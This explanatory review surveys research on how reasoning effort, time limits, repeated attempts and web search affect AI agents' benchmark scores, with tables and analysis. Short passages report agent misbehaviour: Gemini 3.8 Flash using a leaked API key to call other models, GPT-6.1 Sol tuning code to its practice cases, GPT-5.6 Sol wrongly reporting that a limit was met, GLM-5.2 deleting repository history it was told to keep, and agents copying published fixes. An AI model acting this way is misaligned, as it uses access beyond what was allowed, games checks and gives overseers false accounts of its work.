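| 1/64 | 7.5 minutes | 11.1 | 10.9 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 1/32 | 15 minutes | 14.7 | 14.7 | 9.0 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 1/16 | 30 minutes | 21.1 | 17.7 | 14.3 | 9.5 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
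| 1/8 | 1 hour | 27.6 | 26.6 | 22.1 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| 1/4 | 2 hours | 32.3 | 32.1 | 34.1 | 21.4 | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| 1/2 | 4 hours | 38.6 | 37.2 | 43.5 | 31.6 | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| Full | 8 hours | 44.2 | 41.2 | 54.6 | 41.6 | 12.4 | 11.8 |

Every model's score rose at every step. For the two GPT models, each doubling of the limit added roughly five points. If a model gains g points per doubling, its score at limit T is approximately

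$$S(T) = S(T_0) + g \log_2\left(\frac{T}{T_0}\right)$$

where T₀ is the shortest limit. Steady gains per doubling mean sharply falling gains per hour. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 4.2 points when the limit rose from 1/128 to 1/64, and 4.0 when it rose from half to full. On an eight-hour task, the later step takes 64 times as much extra time.

The Claude models followed a different curve, gaining only about two points when the shortest limit was doubled but much more from the last doubling, which added 11.1 points for Fable 5.2 and 10.0 for Opus 5.5. The last doubling added 5.6 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.0 for Sol. On average, the Claude models gained 5.8 points more from it than the GPT models did (95% interval 2.4 to 9.6), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each gained only about 11 points between the shortest and longest limits.

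The models' ranking changed as the time limit increased. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.2 by five to seven points at every limit up to an eighth of the full one. The two were close at a quarter, and Fable 5.2 was ten points ahead at the full limit. Opus 5.5 trailed both GPT models at every shorter limit but matched them at the full limit. Testing these models for half an hour per task would therefore lead to a different recommendation than testing them for eight hours.

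Time limits include time spent waiting for programs to finish, so they don't directly measure reasoning. At the shorter limits, a typical GPT run spent at least 93% of its time generating text, while a typical Claude run spent between 32% and 73%. The GPT models were more likely than the Claude models to run programs in the background and keep working instead of waiting, which may explain some of their advantage when time was short. When the models are compared by tokens used instead of time, GPT-6 Astra scores highest at every token count its runs reached, and Fable 5.2 overtakes it only by using more. At the full time limit, Fable 5.2 averaged 211 million tokens per attempt, against 89 million for Astra.

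The tasks also left plenty of room for improvement. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which a leading model came within a third of the ceiling, and kept only 26 of roughly 400 that had passed automated checks. On ordinary engineering work, where a model might produce a good solution in the first hour, the later doublings would probably add less.

### One long run or two short ones

A company with eight hours for a task can run an agent once for the full time, or run it twice for four hours each and keep the better result. Cole and colleagues compared these approaches using Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on five tasks. In one arm, the agent made a single attempt with the full time limit. In the other, it made two independent attempts with half the limit each, and the one that scored better on the cases the agent could see was submitted. The researchers repeated each arm 48 times for each model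 and task, for 1,440 runs in all. The two arms used about the same amount of computation.

A full-length run scored 5.7 points higher than a run chosen from two half-length runs (95% interval, 4.2 to 7.2). A single half-length run scored 9.7 points below a full-length run on average, and choosing between two half-length runs recovered 4.0 of those points.

| Task | One half-length run compared with one full-length run | Better of two half-length runs compared with one full-length run |
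|---|---|---|
| Extending a language model's context window | −17.8 | −12.7 |
| Designing an aircraft | about −14 | −8.1 |
| Sizing concrete buildings | −9.8 | −7.0 |
| Arranging a program's functions in memory | −5.5 | −0.1 |
| Filling cloud gaps in satellite images | −1.3 | −0.6 |

Selecting by the visible cases identified the better of the two short runs 69% of the time, but even always choosing the better one would have left the score 3.4 points below the long run's. Much of what the long run achieved came from continuing to improve a solution, which neither short run had time to do. On the building and memory tasks, Cole and colleagues compared finished half-length runs with full-length runs at their halfway point and found that the scores were about the same. The agents given less time had just stopped earlier, without working in a more focused way.

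This result compares two runs with one, on five tasks and with two models. It doesn't cover many shorter runs. Extra attempts can still help users with computation to spare. Across fourteen models and 21 of the tasks, picking the best of eight full-length attempts by score on the visible cases added 6.4 points over a random attempt. But that takes eight times the computation, and doubling the time limit once gave the Claude models a larger gain.

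Gains also shrink within a long run. On the building and memory tasks, scores rose by about nine points in the second quarter of a full-length run and by only two in the last. Giving the finished work to a new run of the same model for another hour added half a point, a gain indistinguishable from zero. The new run had the files but none of the earlier run's working, so this result may understate the benefit of an uninterrupted extra hour.

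### What models do with the extra time

The clearest change at higher effort is that agents take more steps. In CoworkerBench, Opus 5.5 went from 16 turns per run to 47, and Fable 5.2 from 18 to 67. The agents used those turns largely to finish work. Barres and colleagues had a language model classify the failures and found that higher effort reduced omissions, such as not informing a colleague or not checking a figure. They found no significant change in how often agents exceeded their authority or leaked private information. An agent that rereads its inbox before the end of the day can find a request it missed, but it can't recall an email in which it promised too much.

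On longer jobs, agents draft, test and revise. At half the time limit in OWE-Bench, a typical run by either Claude model submitted nine versions of its solution, and a typical GPT run submitted five. Agents were good at choosing among their own versions, with the final submission scoring less than two points below the best one on average. More drafts can therefore raise the score with little risk that the agent submits the wrong one. In a few aircraft runs, though, the agent kept working after producing its best design and submitted a worse one.

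Extra time also lets an agent consider more possibilities before it commits to one. The aircraft task allows twelve test flights. Opus 5.5 used all twelve at both time limits, but it took a median of 79 minutes in full-length runs and 51 in half-length ones, so the full-length runs gave it more time between flights to work out what to change. GPT-5's reports in ProfBench fit this explanation, because at high effort it did more hidden reasoning and then wrote a shorter, better report. Looking things up seems to have mattered much less, at least in engineering, where Cole and colleagues found that web search made no measurable difference.

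Better evidence that checking raises scores comes from an experiment that disabled checks. In two OWE-Bench tasks, the agent writes a program that reconstructs machine parts from drawings or 3D scans. GPT-6.1 Sol's programs compared each reconstructed part with the original input and used the result to choose or repair a shape. Cole and colleagues disabled those comparisons in 16 of Sol's finished programs and changed nothing else. Scores on hidden parts fell by about 26 points. This shows how much comparing a draft with its source can contribute, but it doesn't measure the value of checking during a run, because the checks were part of the delivered programs and not something Sol did while writing them.

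### Which tasks gain most

Gains tend to be large when a task has many separate requirements and missing one spoils the result. In CoworkerBench, higher effort raised the share of individual checks passed from about 79% to 84%, averaged across the nine models. The share of tasks solved rose more, by almost nine points, because a task counts as solved only if the agent passes every check. If a task had six independent checks, the same improvement on each would raise the chance of passing all six from 24% to 35%. EverydayBench's pass rule is less strict but can have a similar effect. ProfBench and the MBABench-2.0 ablation give partial credit, so fixing one omission earns only the marks for that omission.

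Strict scoring alone doesn't ensure that more time raises scores, as the small gains in *HANDBOOK.md* show. It also helps if the agent can measure its progress while it works, with a test that resembles the final one. Among the five tasks in the split-run experiment, halving the time hurt results least on satellite images, where the score that agents could see identified the better of two runs only about half the time. Time mattered most for extending a language model's context window, where the agent could train and test the model repeatedly, with each round building on the last. With only five tasks, this pattern is plausible but not established.

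How much a model gains also depends on how much it already does at low effort. Opus 5.5 left so much undone at that setting that it had a lot of room to improve. A model that already works through a task step by step at its lowest setting has less to gain from a higher one, which may be why DeepSeek V4.1 Flash barely improved. At low effort, it already took 37 turns and used nearly 12,000 reasoning tokens per run.

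The field of work doesn't reliably predict how much more reasoning will help. Physics and chemistry both involve long chains of calculation, yet in ProfBench more reasoning raised GPT-5's chemistry score by 13.8 points and slightly lowered its physics score. Financial modelling also involves long calculations, but Poeltl and colleagues traced 44% of wrong results to misread instructions, such as an agent paying staff a full month's salary twice a month. An agent that makes that mistake can spend more time checking its totals without finding it.

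## When does more reasoning fail to help?

People who report that extra reasoning "didn't help" may mean that a model's average score stayed about the same. They may also mean that it failed particular tasks it had solved at lower effort, which can happen even while its average rises, or that extra reasoning made it more likely to fail the same work. Showing this last kind of harm takes repeated runs, or a similar decline across many tasks or models, because a drop between two scores may only reflect variation from run to run.

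### No gain on average

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) tested agents on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. It ran four of its models at two effort settings. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 ran with reasoning off and at "high", while OpenAI's o4-mini ran at low and high. Accuracy was the same or lower at the higher setting in 21 of 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark.

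According to the abstract, higher effort ended up "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 combinations include ties. That count is also close to chance, since accuracy would be the same or lower in at least about 18 of the 36 combinations if effort made no difference. The result is therefore evidence against a large, general benefit in these 2025 models, but only weak evidence of harm. The "high" setting was also modest for the Claude models, which got 4,096 reasoning tokens, whereas reasoning models can now use tens of thousands on one problem.

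Later work mostly finds that more reasoning helps. All nine models in CoworkerBench scored higher with more effort, and all six in OWE-Bench scored higher with more time. Sun and colleagues (October 2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks and found gains in most cases. On competition mathematics, seven of the eight models did better at the highest effort tested than at the lowest setting with reasoning switched on. The table makes the same comparison for the two agent benchmarks, Terminal-Bench (89 command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (a sample of 44 tasks that involve repairing real software). The SWE-Bench Pro figures come from a corrected version that stops agents from copying published fixes.

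| Model | Effort settings compared | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | low → xhigh | 49.4% → 70.8% | 47.7% → 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | low → xhigh | 65.2% → 74.2% | 50.0% → 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | low → xhigh | 76.4% → 82.0% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | low → xhigh | 57.3% → 75.3% | 56.8% → 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | high → max | 71.9% → 71.9% | 54.5% → 43.2% |
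| Inkling | low → max | 31.5% → 37.1% | 25.0% → 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | low → max | 77.5% → 73.0% | 54.5% → 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | low → max | 56.2% → 69.7% | 54.5% → 72.7% |

Scores rose in 11 of the 16 comparisons, did not change in two and fell in three. The individual changes are imprecise because each model attempted each task only once per setting. On the SWE-Bench Pro sample, a different result on one task changes the score by 2.3 percentage points.

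The disagreement with Kapoor and colleagues may come partly from their choice of baseline. An agent with reasoning switched off can compensate by taking more steps. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 75.3% of Terminal-Bench with reasoning off, the same as at xhigh and 18 percentage points more than at low. Inkling did better with reasoning off (42.7%) than at any other setting. Comparing "off" with "high" can therefore show no gain even where comparing "low" with "high" would show a large one.

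Whether effort helps can also depend on how researchers measure the result. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a data analyst's job to two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. The agents received records of a game in which networked players share letters to form words, and had to build a model that either predicted a player's next action or simulated whole games. In each run, the agent aimed to do well on one of four measures, and the researchers scored its model on games it hadn't seen.

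| Task | Measure | Pattern as effort rose | p-value for effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Telling all four actions apart | Flat | 0.075 |
| Predict the next action | Probability given to rare actions | Improved | 0.108 |
| Simulate a game | Matching players' activity totals | Flat | 0.926 |
| Simulate a game | Matching how much successive words differ | Improved | 0.029 |

Because they ran four tests, He and colleagues required a p-value below 0.0125, and none of the four results met it. A real benefit on the last measure is still plausible, because a separate test for a steady upward trend gave a p-value of 0.009. The experiment had 140 valid runs and tried no configuration more than once, so it could easily have missed modest gains. The extra effort clearly changed how the agents worked. Between the lowest and highest settings, Claude Code's median token use (excluding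 stored text that it reread) rose from 29,400 to 91,600, and both agents wrote much longer programs.

### Tasks solved at low effort and lost at higher effort

When a model's reasoning effort increases, its average score can hide both gains and losses on individual tasks. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol from high to xhigh effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five tasks it had failed at high but failed eight it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. Losses also occur when the total rises. On a set of graduate-level science questions, moving Inkling from low to medium effort gained 21 questions and lost five, for a net gain of 16. Each of the eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest.

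It's tempting to conclude that the extra reasoning spoiled those tasks, but ordinary variation between runs produces the same pattern. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p at low effort and q at high effort. If the runs are independent, then

$$P(\text{lost}) = p(1-q), \qquad P(\text{gained}) = (1-p)q$$

and the chance of a gain exceeds the chance of a loss by q − p. Take 100 tasks on which higher effort raises the chance of success from 75% to 80%. On average the model will gain 20 tasks and lose 15, although effort helped on every one of them.

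GPT-5.6 Sol's result fits this explanation. It lost eight tasks and gained five. If each change was equally likely to be a loss or a gain, a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time. Each agent ran each task only once at each setting, so there is no way to tell which of the eight lost tasks, if any, became harder for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Sun and colleagues tested whether losses persist with more runs by analysing published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks. The results covered five of their eight models, with four runs per task at each effort level. They counted a task as solved if any of the four runs passed, so a model lost a task only if it had solved it at the lower effort level and failed all four runs at the higher one. Every model still lost at least one task at every step up in effort. Between high and xhigh, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12,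 so its total fell from 90 to 85.

Running a task four times reduces the role of luck but does not remove it. A model with a 30% chance of success per run will solve a task at least once in four tries 76% of the time and fail all four tries 24% of the time. Even with no change in ability, it would therefore solve such a task at low effort and fail it at high effort about 18% of the time. Sun and colleagues found that reversals in the repeated runs occurred at rates comparable to chance, and do not present them as systematic declines.

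A reversal still matters to someone who runs an agent only once, because the higher setting may fail on a job that the lower one would have completed. But one success at low effort doesn't show that low effort was the better choice for that job, because the agent might have failed on a second try at the same setting.

### When extra reasoning does harm

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that more reasoning can do harm. The study put models in small teams on 240 tasks, with a scripted teammate who created a problem. It scored each model only on tasks the model could solve alone when given all the facts, and ran each team test three times. Six models did the tasks at high effort and at their default setting, which was the lightest reasoning available. High effort raised the overall scores of five models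 by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by 3.7 points.

All six models, however, got worse at handling conflict. In these tasks, the model divides resources with a teammate and is told to seek the highest combined value. The teammate pushes for a different split and threatens to walk away. In one negotiation over camping supplies, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the best possible split, worth 39 points, but accepted the teammate's split, worth 37, when the teammate threatened to leave.

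At high effort, conflict scores fell by 0.3 to 11.7 points. Across the six models, 46 tasks got worse and 20 got better, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.002). Wu and colleagues also paired runs of the same task. In 66 pairs the model gave in only at high effort, and in 37 it gave in only at default effort. Because these results agree, they are much stronger evidence of a decline than a list of tasks that changed outcome once.

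How harmful this is depends on the scoring. Wu and colleagues gave no credit for giving in and half credit for holding firm without fully succeeding. Yet among models at their default settings, agreements reached after giving in kept 93% of the best combined value, compared with 92% in the half-credit runs. A company that wants its agent to hold out for the best terms would see a decline at high effort, but one that mainly wants an agreement might not mind.

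Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell by 25.7 points at high effort on tasks that test whether a model acts on a need nobody has assigned to it. In one such task, a supplier announces a price rise, and the model should notice that a colleague on leave has a large order planned for after the increase. At high effort, Kimi wrote more text but used its tools less, so it read less of the team's workspace, and in its failed runs it never mentioned the problem. The extra reasoning seems to have narrowed its attention to its own assignment. The other five models took the initiative more often at high effort, and the average across all six rose by 8.4 points.

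Longer reasoning can also give irrelevant details more influence. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. Some were simple counting questions padded with distracting information. Claude models grew more distracted as their reasoning lengthened, while OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractions but relied too heavily on familiar problem framings. In prediction tasks, longer reasoning could also shift models from sensible assumptions to misleading correlations. The study shows that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't establish how often this happens in professional work, because the researchers designed the tasks to expose the problem and used models from 2025.

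### Checks that test the wrong thing

Agents at higher effort check their work more, which should help. In data from Kapoor and colleagues, agents that explicitly verified a result were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. But this is a correlation, and agents may get further on tasks that are going well and so have more to check.

Sun and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to label the steps in a sample of runs and counted the checks at low and high effort. Claude Sonnet 5's own checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3 per run on Terminal-Bench tasks it passed at both settings, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. On corrected SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked more at high effort, whether they passed the tasks at both settings or failed them at both. The extra checking did not change the result on any of these tasks.

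Extra checking doesn't help if it misses something the task requires. In a Terminal-Bench task about inserting DNA, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the grader found that it did not. Its low-effort run passed. In another task, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository. At max effort, it did more checking but also rewrote the repository's history, removing a record that the task required it to preserve. Its lower-effort run kept that record and passed. These are single runs, so they illustrate how checking can fail but don't show that higher effort caused the failures.

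Cole and colleagues tested whether telling agents to check would improve their work. They did this in the experiment that gave finished solutions to the building and memory tasks to a new run for another hour. Each of the 192 solutions, by Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, went through this twice. In one version, the agent received a neutral instruction to improve the solution. In the other, it also had to:

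- score the existing solution on the practice cases
- hold back some of those cases for testing where feasible
- compare every change with the existing solution under the same conditions
- resubmit the original if no change proved better.

Telling agents to validate changed their behaviour but not their average score. They resubmitted the original unchanged in 17.7% of runs, compared with 2.6% under the neutral instruction. The extra caution prevented some bad changes but also some good ones. Agents told to validate made the solution worse in 23% of runs, compared with 25% for those not told to, and improved it in 35%, compared with 54%. The average difference in score on the hidden cases was −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 1.7, which rules out all but a small average effect for these two tasks and models.

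Much of the failure comes from the practice cases. Of the 92 runs across both versions that left the solution worse, 80 had a practice score that held steady or rose, so the agents could have checked those changes carefully and still accepted them. Elsewhere in OWE-Bench, Sol had to speed up MicroPython, a compact version of Python. It wrote shortcuts for individual practice programs and measured speed only on those programs. The gain disappeared on new programs, and more checking of the same kind would not have revealed this.

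When Cole and colleagues disabled the checks in Sol's part-reconstruction programs, its scores fell by 47 points on the practice parts, which the agent already had, and by 26 points on the hidden parts. The checks were therefore useful, but they helped less on the hidden parts.

An agent may also misjudge its work because it has written a poor test. When He and colleagues asked agents to simulate the word game, many agents overrated their simulators, and higher effort didn't make the simulators more realistic. In one run at maximum effort, the simulated games passed the agent's own check, but the researchers' software rejected almost all of them, for example because players formed words from letters they didn't have.

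### Missing information and misread images

More reasoning can't replace information that a model lacks. In the word-game experiment, agents that received twice as much training data on how people play built simulators that matched players' activity totals much better (p < 0.001), but reasoning effort had no detectable effect on that measure.

That result concerns missing data. None of these experiments separately tests facts that a model never learned in training, but the limit should be similar. More reasoning may help a model notice that a fact could be out of date, but it won't supply the new one.

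More reasoning sometimes fails to help because of problems in the test environment. Kapoor and colleagues examined runs on three benchmarks and found that in roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one barrier, such as a crashing browser, an unavailable file or a missing software library. An agent can sometimes work around such a barrier, but more reasoning won't recover the contents of a file it can't open. Instructions can also limit the benefit of reasoning. One benchmark's instructions were not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer even after finding the information it needed.

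A similar problem could occur when the facts are in a drawing, a chart or the layout of a page, because a model that misreads the image would base any later reasoning on a wrong description. Such misreading may partly explain why GPT-5's slide decks in GDPval still had so many faults after OpenAI had the model inspect them, although GPT-5 may also have seen some of the faults and failed to fix them.

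## What do web search and code execution add?

Web search can supply facts that more reasoning can't, and running a program can make a calculation reliable. Two 2026 studies gave models the same tasks with and without tools. In one, every model scored higher on Japanese finance exams when it had a terminal and web access, some by more than 20 points. In the other, web search made no measurable difference on engineering tasks lasting several hours.

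### Finance exams with and without tools

*JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tests 12 models on 321 questions from six Japanese certification exams in accounting, tax, financial planning, banking and bookkeeping. About 60% of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest require a figure, a completed form or an essay. The exams date from May to August 2026, after the reported training cutoffs of three models. The other nine have no reported cutoff. Because Japanese tax and accounting rules change often, the instructions specified which date's laws to apply.

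Without tools, a model answered each question in a single response, while with tools it could use a command line and browse the web for up to six hours per question. Every model ran at its highest effort setting, three times in each condition. Sugiura and colleagues tried two or three harnesses per model and reported the best result. The last column below shows the gain in Terminus-2, a harness that all 12 models used.

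| Model | Without tools | With tools, best harness | Gain in points | Gain in Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.8 | 96.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.6 | 97.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.8 | 94.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.4 | 92.9 | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 79.9 | 91.0 | 11.1 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.1 | 91.5 | 18.4 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 62.5 | 85.9 | 23.4 | 20.8 |
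| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 62.1 | 86.3 | 24.2 | 23.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.1 | 74.7 | 15.6 | 11.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 58.2 | 75.1 | 16.9 | 11.9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 57.7 | 87.6 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 50.9 | 75.8 | 24.9 | 22.3 |

The strongest models gained the least from tools, partly because they had little room to improve. Fable 5 could have gained at most 4.2 points. GPT-6 Astra gained 3.7 points and GLM 5.3 Flash gained 29.9, but Astra recovered 58% of the marks it had lost without tools, compared with 71% for GLM. Fable 5 recovered only 14%.

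Tools cut the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 45 points to 23, but the models' ranking changed little. Sugiura and colleagues suggest that a model's own knowledge helps it decide what to look up and how to apply what it finds. Consistent with this, GLM 5.3 Flash used the search engine DuckDuckGo on 47% of questions, while the two proprietary models examined used it on at most 11%, perhaps because they could identify the relevant law without searching. But models with more knowledge also tend to be better at other things, including using tools, so the stable ranking doesn't prove that knowledge is the reason.

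### What the models were missing

To find out why models failed without tools, Sugiura and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read every answer that earned less than half marks and identify the first error that led to the failure. One of the researchers independently labelled 30 of the failures and agreed with GPT-5.1 on 26. For most models, missing or mistaken knowledge was the most common cause, and pure calculation errors were rare. Often a model could explain the purpose of a legal provision but couldn't list its requirements.

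The scores on individual exams fit this explanation. The two bookkeeping exams consist mostly of short calculations, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored about 89% on both without tools. It scored 40% on the tax accountant exam, which relies heavily on tax law. GLM 5.3 Flash scored about 80% on the bookkeeping exams and 24% on the tax exam. The tax exam is also harder because it requires long answers and up to 40 linked entries on a form, so knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

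The models used their tools mainly to look things up. The four models whose commands the researchers analysed retrieved information from the web on 56% to 66% of questions and ran calculations on 9% to 28%. All four visited the Japanese government's database of statutes more than any other site.

A lookup can change the result, as it did when Fable 5 had to identify which two of four statements about company accounts were correct. In March 2026, after the model's reported training cutoff in January, an amendment had merged two sets of accounting rules and renumbered their articles. Without tools, Fable 5 relied on the old rules and failed in all three runs. With tools, it requested the statutes in force on 1 April 2026, found that the section it needed had moved, and read the new version. It answered correctly in all three runs. The run that Sugiura and colleagues describe in detail took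 17 turns and 39 minutes.

More reasoning added less than tools did on the same questions. Without tools, raising effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved the six models' scores by between 1.4 points (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and 7.4 points (Kimi K3). DeepSeek's output more than doubled in the process, and access to tools then added another 18.4 points. The gap was smaller for Kimi K3, which gained 11.1 points from tools in its best harness but only 6.2 in Terminus-2, less than it had gained from effort.

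### Gains that may not come from the tools

A model needs a harness to use tools, and the gain from tools depended on which harness it used. All 12 models improved in Terminus-2 and mini-SWE-agent, the two harnesses they had in common, but some did worse in other harnesses. The average gain was 13.3 points in Terminus-2 and 15.3 in each model's best harness. In Claude Code, made by its own developer, Fable 5 scored 91.9, nearly four points less than without tools. Kimi K2.6 lost more in its developer's harness, Kimi Code, scoring 43.9 compared with 59.1 without tools.

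Some of the gain may come from working in several turns. Five of the weaker models (Qwen3.8 Flash, Mistral Large 4, GLM 5.3 Flash and the two MiMo models) sometimes reasoned until they hit the output limit of about 131,000 tokens and gave no answer. All five gained at least 16.9 points with tools. If working in shorter steps made them more likely to finish, part of that gain did not come from looking things up. This can't fully explain the large gains, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K2.6 did not have this problem and still gained 18.4 and 15.6 points.

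A model with a terminal can also get help that the evaluator didn't intend. In early experiments, Sugiura and colleagues accidentally left a key to a paid AI service in the models' workspace and omitted the diagrams for an inheritance-tax question. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the key and made 59 calls to other models. It asked one to solve the problem and others to make legal judgments and check its calculations. The researchers fixed these faults before the runs they reported. They had also banned answer keys. In eight of the 11,556 Terminus-2 attempts, a published answer appeared in the search results and the model gave the same answer, so the researchers gave those attempts no marks.

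### Engineering tasks where search made no difference

Cole and colleagues tested search on OWE-Bench, their set of 26 long engineering tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol, GLM-5.3, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each attempted every task eight times with search and eight times without. With search, an agent could make up to 50 searches and 100 page requests in a copy of the web dated 1 October 2026. Agents could run code in both conditions, so the experiment isolates the effect of search.

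Search raised the average task reward by 0.003 (95% interval −0.011 to 0.018), on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. None of the 26 tasks showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing.

An obvious objection is that agents mostly ignored the tool. They used it in only 13% of the trials in which it was available. If a share u of trials use search, and search improves those trials by b on average, the measured effect of offering search is

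$$E = u \times b$$

assuming that search makes no difference to agents that don't use it. With u at 0.13, even the top of the interval, 0.018, would be consistent with a benefit of about 0.14 in the trials that did search. So the first experiment could have missed a substantial benefit.

In the follow-up experiment, which was designed to make agents search, Cole and colleagues told Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to research existing methods, papers and libraries before writing any code, and to reuse whatever fitted. The agents searched in 79 of the 80 trials, which covered five tasks. A control group received the same instruction but had no web access, so it had to rely on what the model knew and what was already in its workspace. The difference in reward between the two groups was 0.000, with an interval from −0.035 to 0.035. Because nearly every agent with web access searched, trials without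 a search barely dilute the estimate, and the interval is consistent with a benefit of at most about 0.035 per trial.

This answers the objection that agents failed to use search, at least for these two models and five tasks, but it doesn't show that they searched well. An agent told to search at the start may look up different things from one that searches when it gets stuck. The control runs also ran two days after the search runs, so a change in the models' service could have affected one group more than the other, although nothing suggests that it did.

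To understand the result, the researchers reviewed 363 trials in which agents had used the web, including some from outside these two experiments. Web material changed the final product in 110 of them. The reviewers judged that it helped in 72 of those, neither helped nor hurt in three, and had an unclear effect in the other 35. They found none in which it made the product worse, but in three other trials agents spent at least two hours on ideas from the web that they later abandoned.

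Search helped in 72 trials, but scores didn't rise. One likely reason is that the models already knew most of what they found. Of the 180 ideas from the web that ended up in a final product, 132 also appeared in runs by the same model without web access. The most useful lookups were often small technical details. One Opus 5.5 agent had already planned a faster program for a graphics chip when it looked up the exact form of an instruction, and it had a working version nine minutes later. Methods taken from elsewhere often didn't suit the task. GPT-6.1 Sol built a mathematical shortcut it had read about, found that it made the program 2% to 20% slower, and dropped it.

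The design of OWE-Bench also limits what search could contribute. The benchmark includes only tasks where adapting published work would still leave a lot of engineering to do, and it bans downloads. An engineer who finds a suitable library can usually install it, and an agent with the same freedom might benefit more from search.

### Finding the right document

The exam and engineering results fit the explanation that search helps when the model lacks a fact it needs, but does little when the model has trouble applying what it already knows. Plain factual questions are the clearest case. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model it tested without tools, answered 55.3% of such questions correctly, and that tools make scores almost perfect.

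Web search produces a smaller but still large gain on questions about professional knowledge. *ORQA* (2026) covers 480 questions about knowledge used in particular occupations. Without tools, even the best models answered fewer than two-thirds of the multiple-choice versions correctly. With a basic web search, the leading models scored 78% to 80%, a gain of at least 11 points for the best model. They scored about 71% to 73% with search when they had to write their own answers.

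A fact can be public and still be hard to find. Databricks, a data software company, built *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) from nearly a century of US Treasury Bulletins, which contain 89,000 pages and more than 26 million numbers. Each of its 133 questions has a single correct answer, which the model must usually work out from figures in the tables. Databricks tested leading models of early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with increasing access to the information:

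| What the model could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | less than 5% |
| Its own knowledge and the web | less than 12% |
| The full set of bulletins | 34.1% on average |

Web access helped only a little. Supplying the bulletins helped much more, but the models also used them inside full agent harnesses, which may account for some of the improvement. Even with all the documents, every agent answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

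The agents struggled partly because the documents were hard to read. Many bulletins are scans, their tables have several levels of headings and long footnotes, and later issues revise earlier figures. When Databricks converted the documents into a structured form with its own software, accuracy rose by an average of 16.1% relative to each agent's earlier score. On a score of 34.1%, that would be about five and a half points. Databricks sells this software, so it has an interest in the result, but the gain is plausible because an agent that reads a number from the wrong column will get the wrong answer even if its calculations are correct.

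Models had similar trouble finding documents for longer reports. Developers had announced large gains from web search on Humanity's Last Exam, an academic test, so Wang and colleagues tested search on their own professional tasks. They removed the documents that normally come with each task. Many models then asked for the missing material, particularly in finance and consulting. All the documents were available online, but letting models search for them recovered only 4.1% to 7.0% of performance. The models read 120,000 to 240,000 tokens per task, four to twelve times as much text as the original documents contained. Much of what they read was probably irrelevant.

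This may help explain why search worked so well on the Japanese exams. Each question has a narrow answer in a known body of law, and the government publishes the statutes in one database that a program can query by date. By contrast, a consultant's question about an unfamiliar company might require a dozen documents from different places, and the model may lack information about which ones exist.

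### When search makes answers worse

Search can also lower scores. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains questions written with 182 finance and legal professionals, based on their own work and the questions clients ask them. A language model marked the answers against rubrics the experts wrote. The researchers tested five models with and without web search on the 300 hardest finance questions and the 250 hardest legal ones. The scores below are out of 100.

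| Model | Finance, no search | Finance, search | Change | Law, no search | Law, search | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.4 | 38.2 | −1.2 | 37.7 | 38.3 | +0.6 |
| o3 | 33.6 | 34.7 | +1.1 | 35.2 | 39.8 | +4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.3 | 29.0 | −3.3 | 29.4 | 28.1 | −1.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 31.4 | 33.3 | +1.9 | 32.5 | 37.4 | +4.9 |
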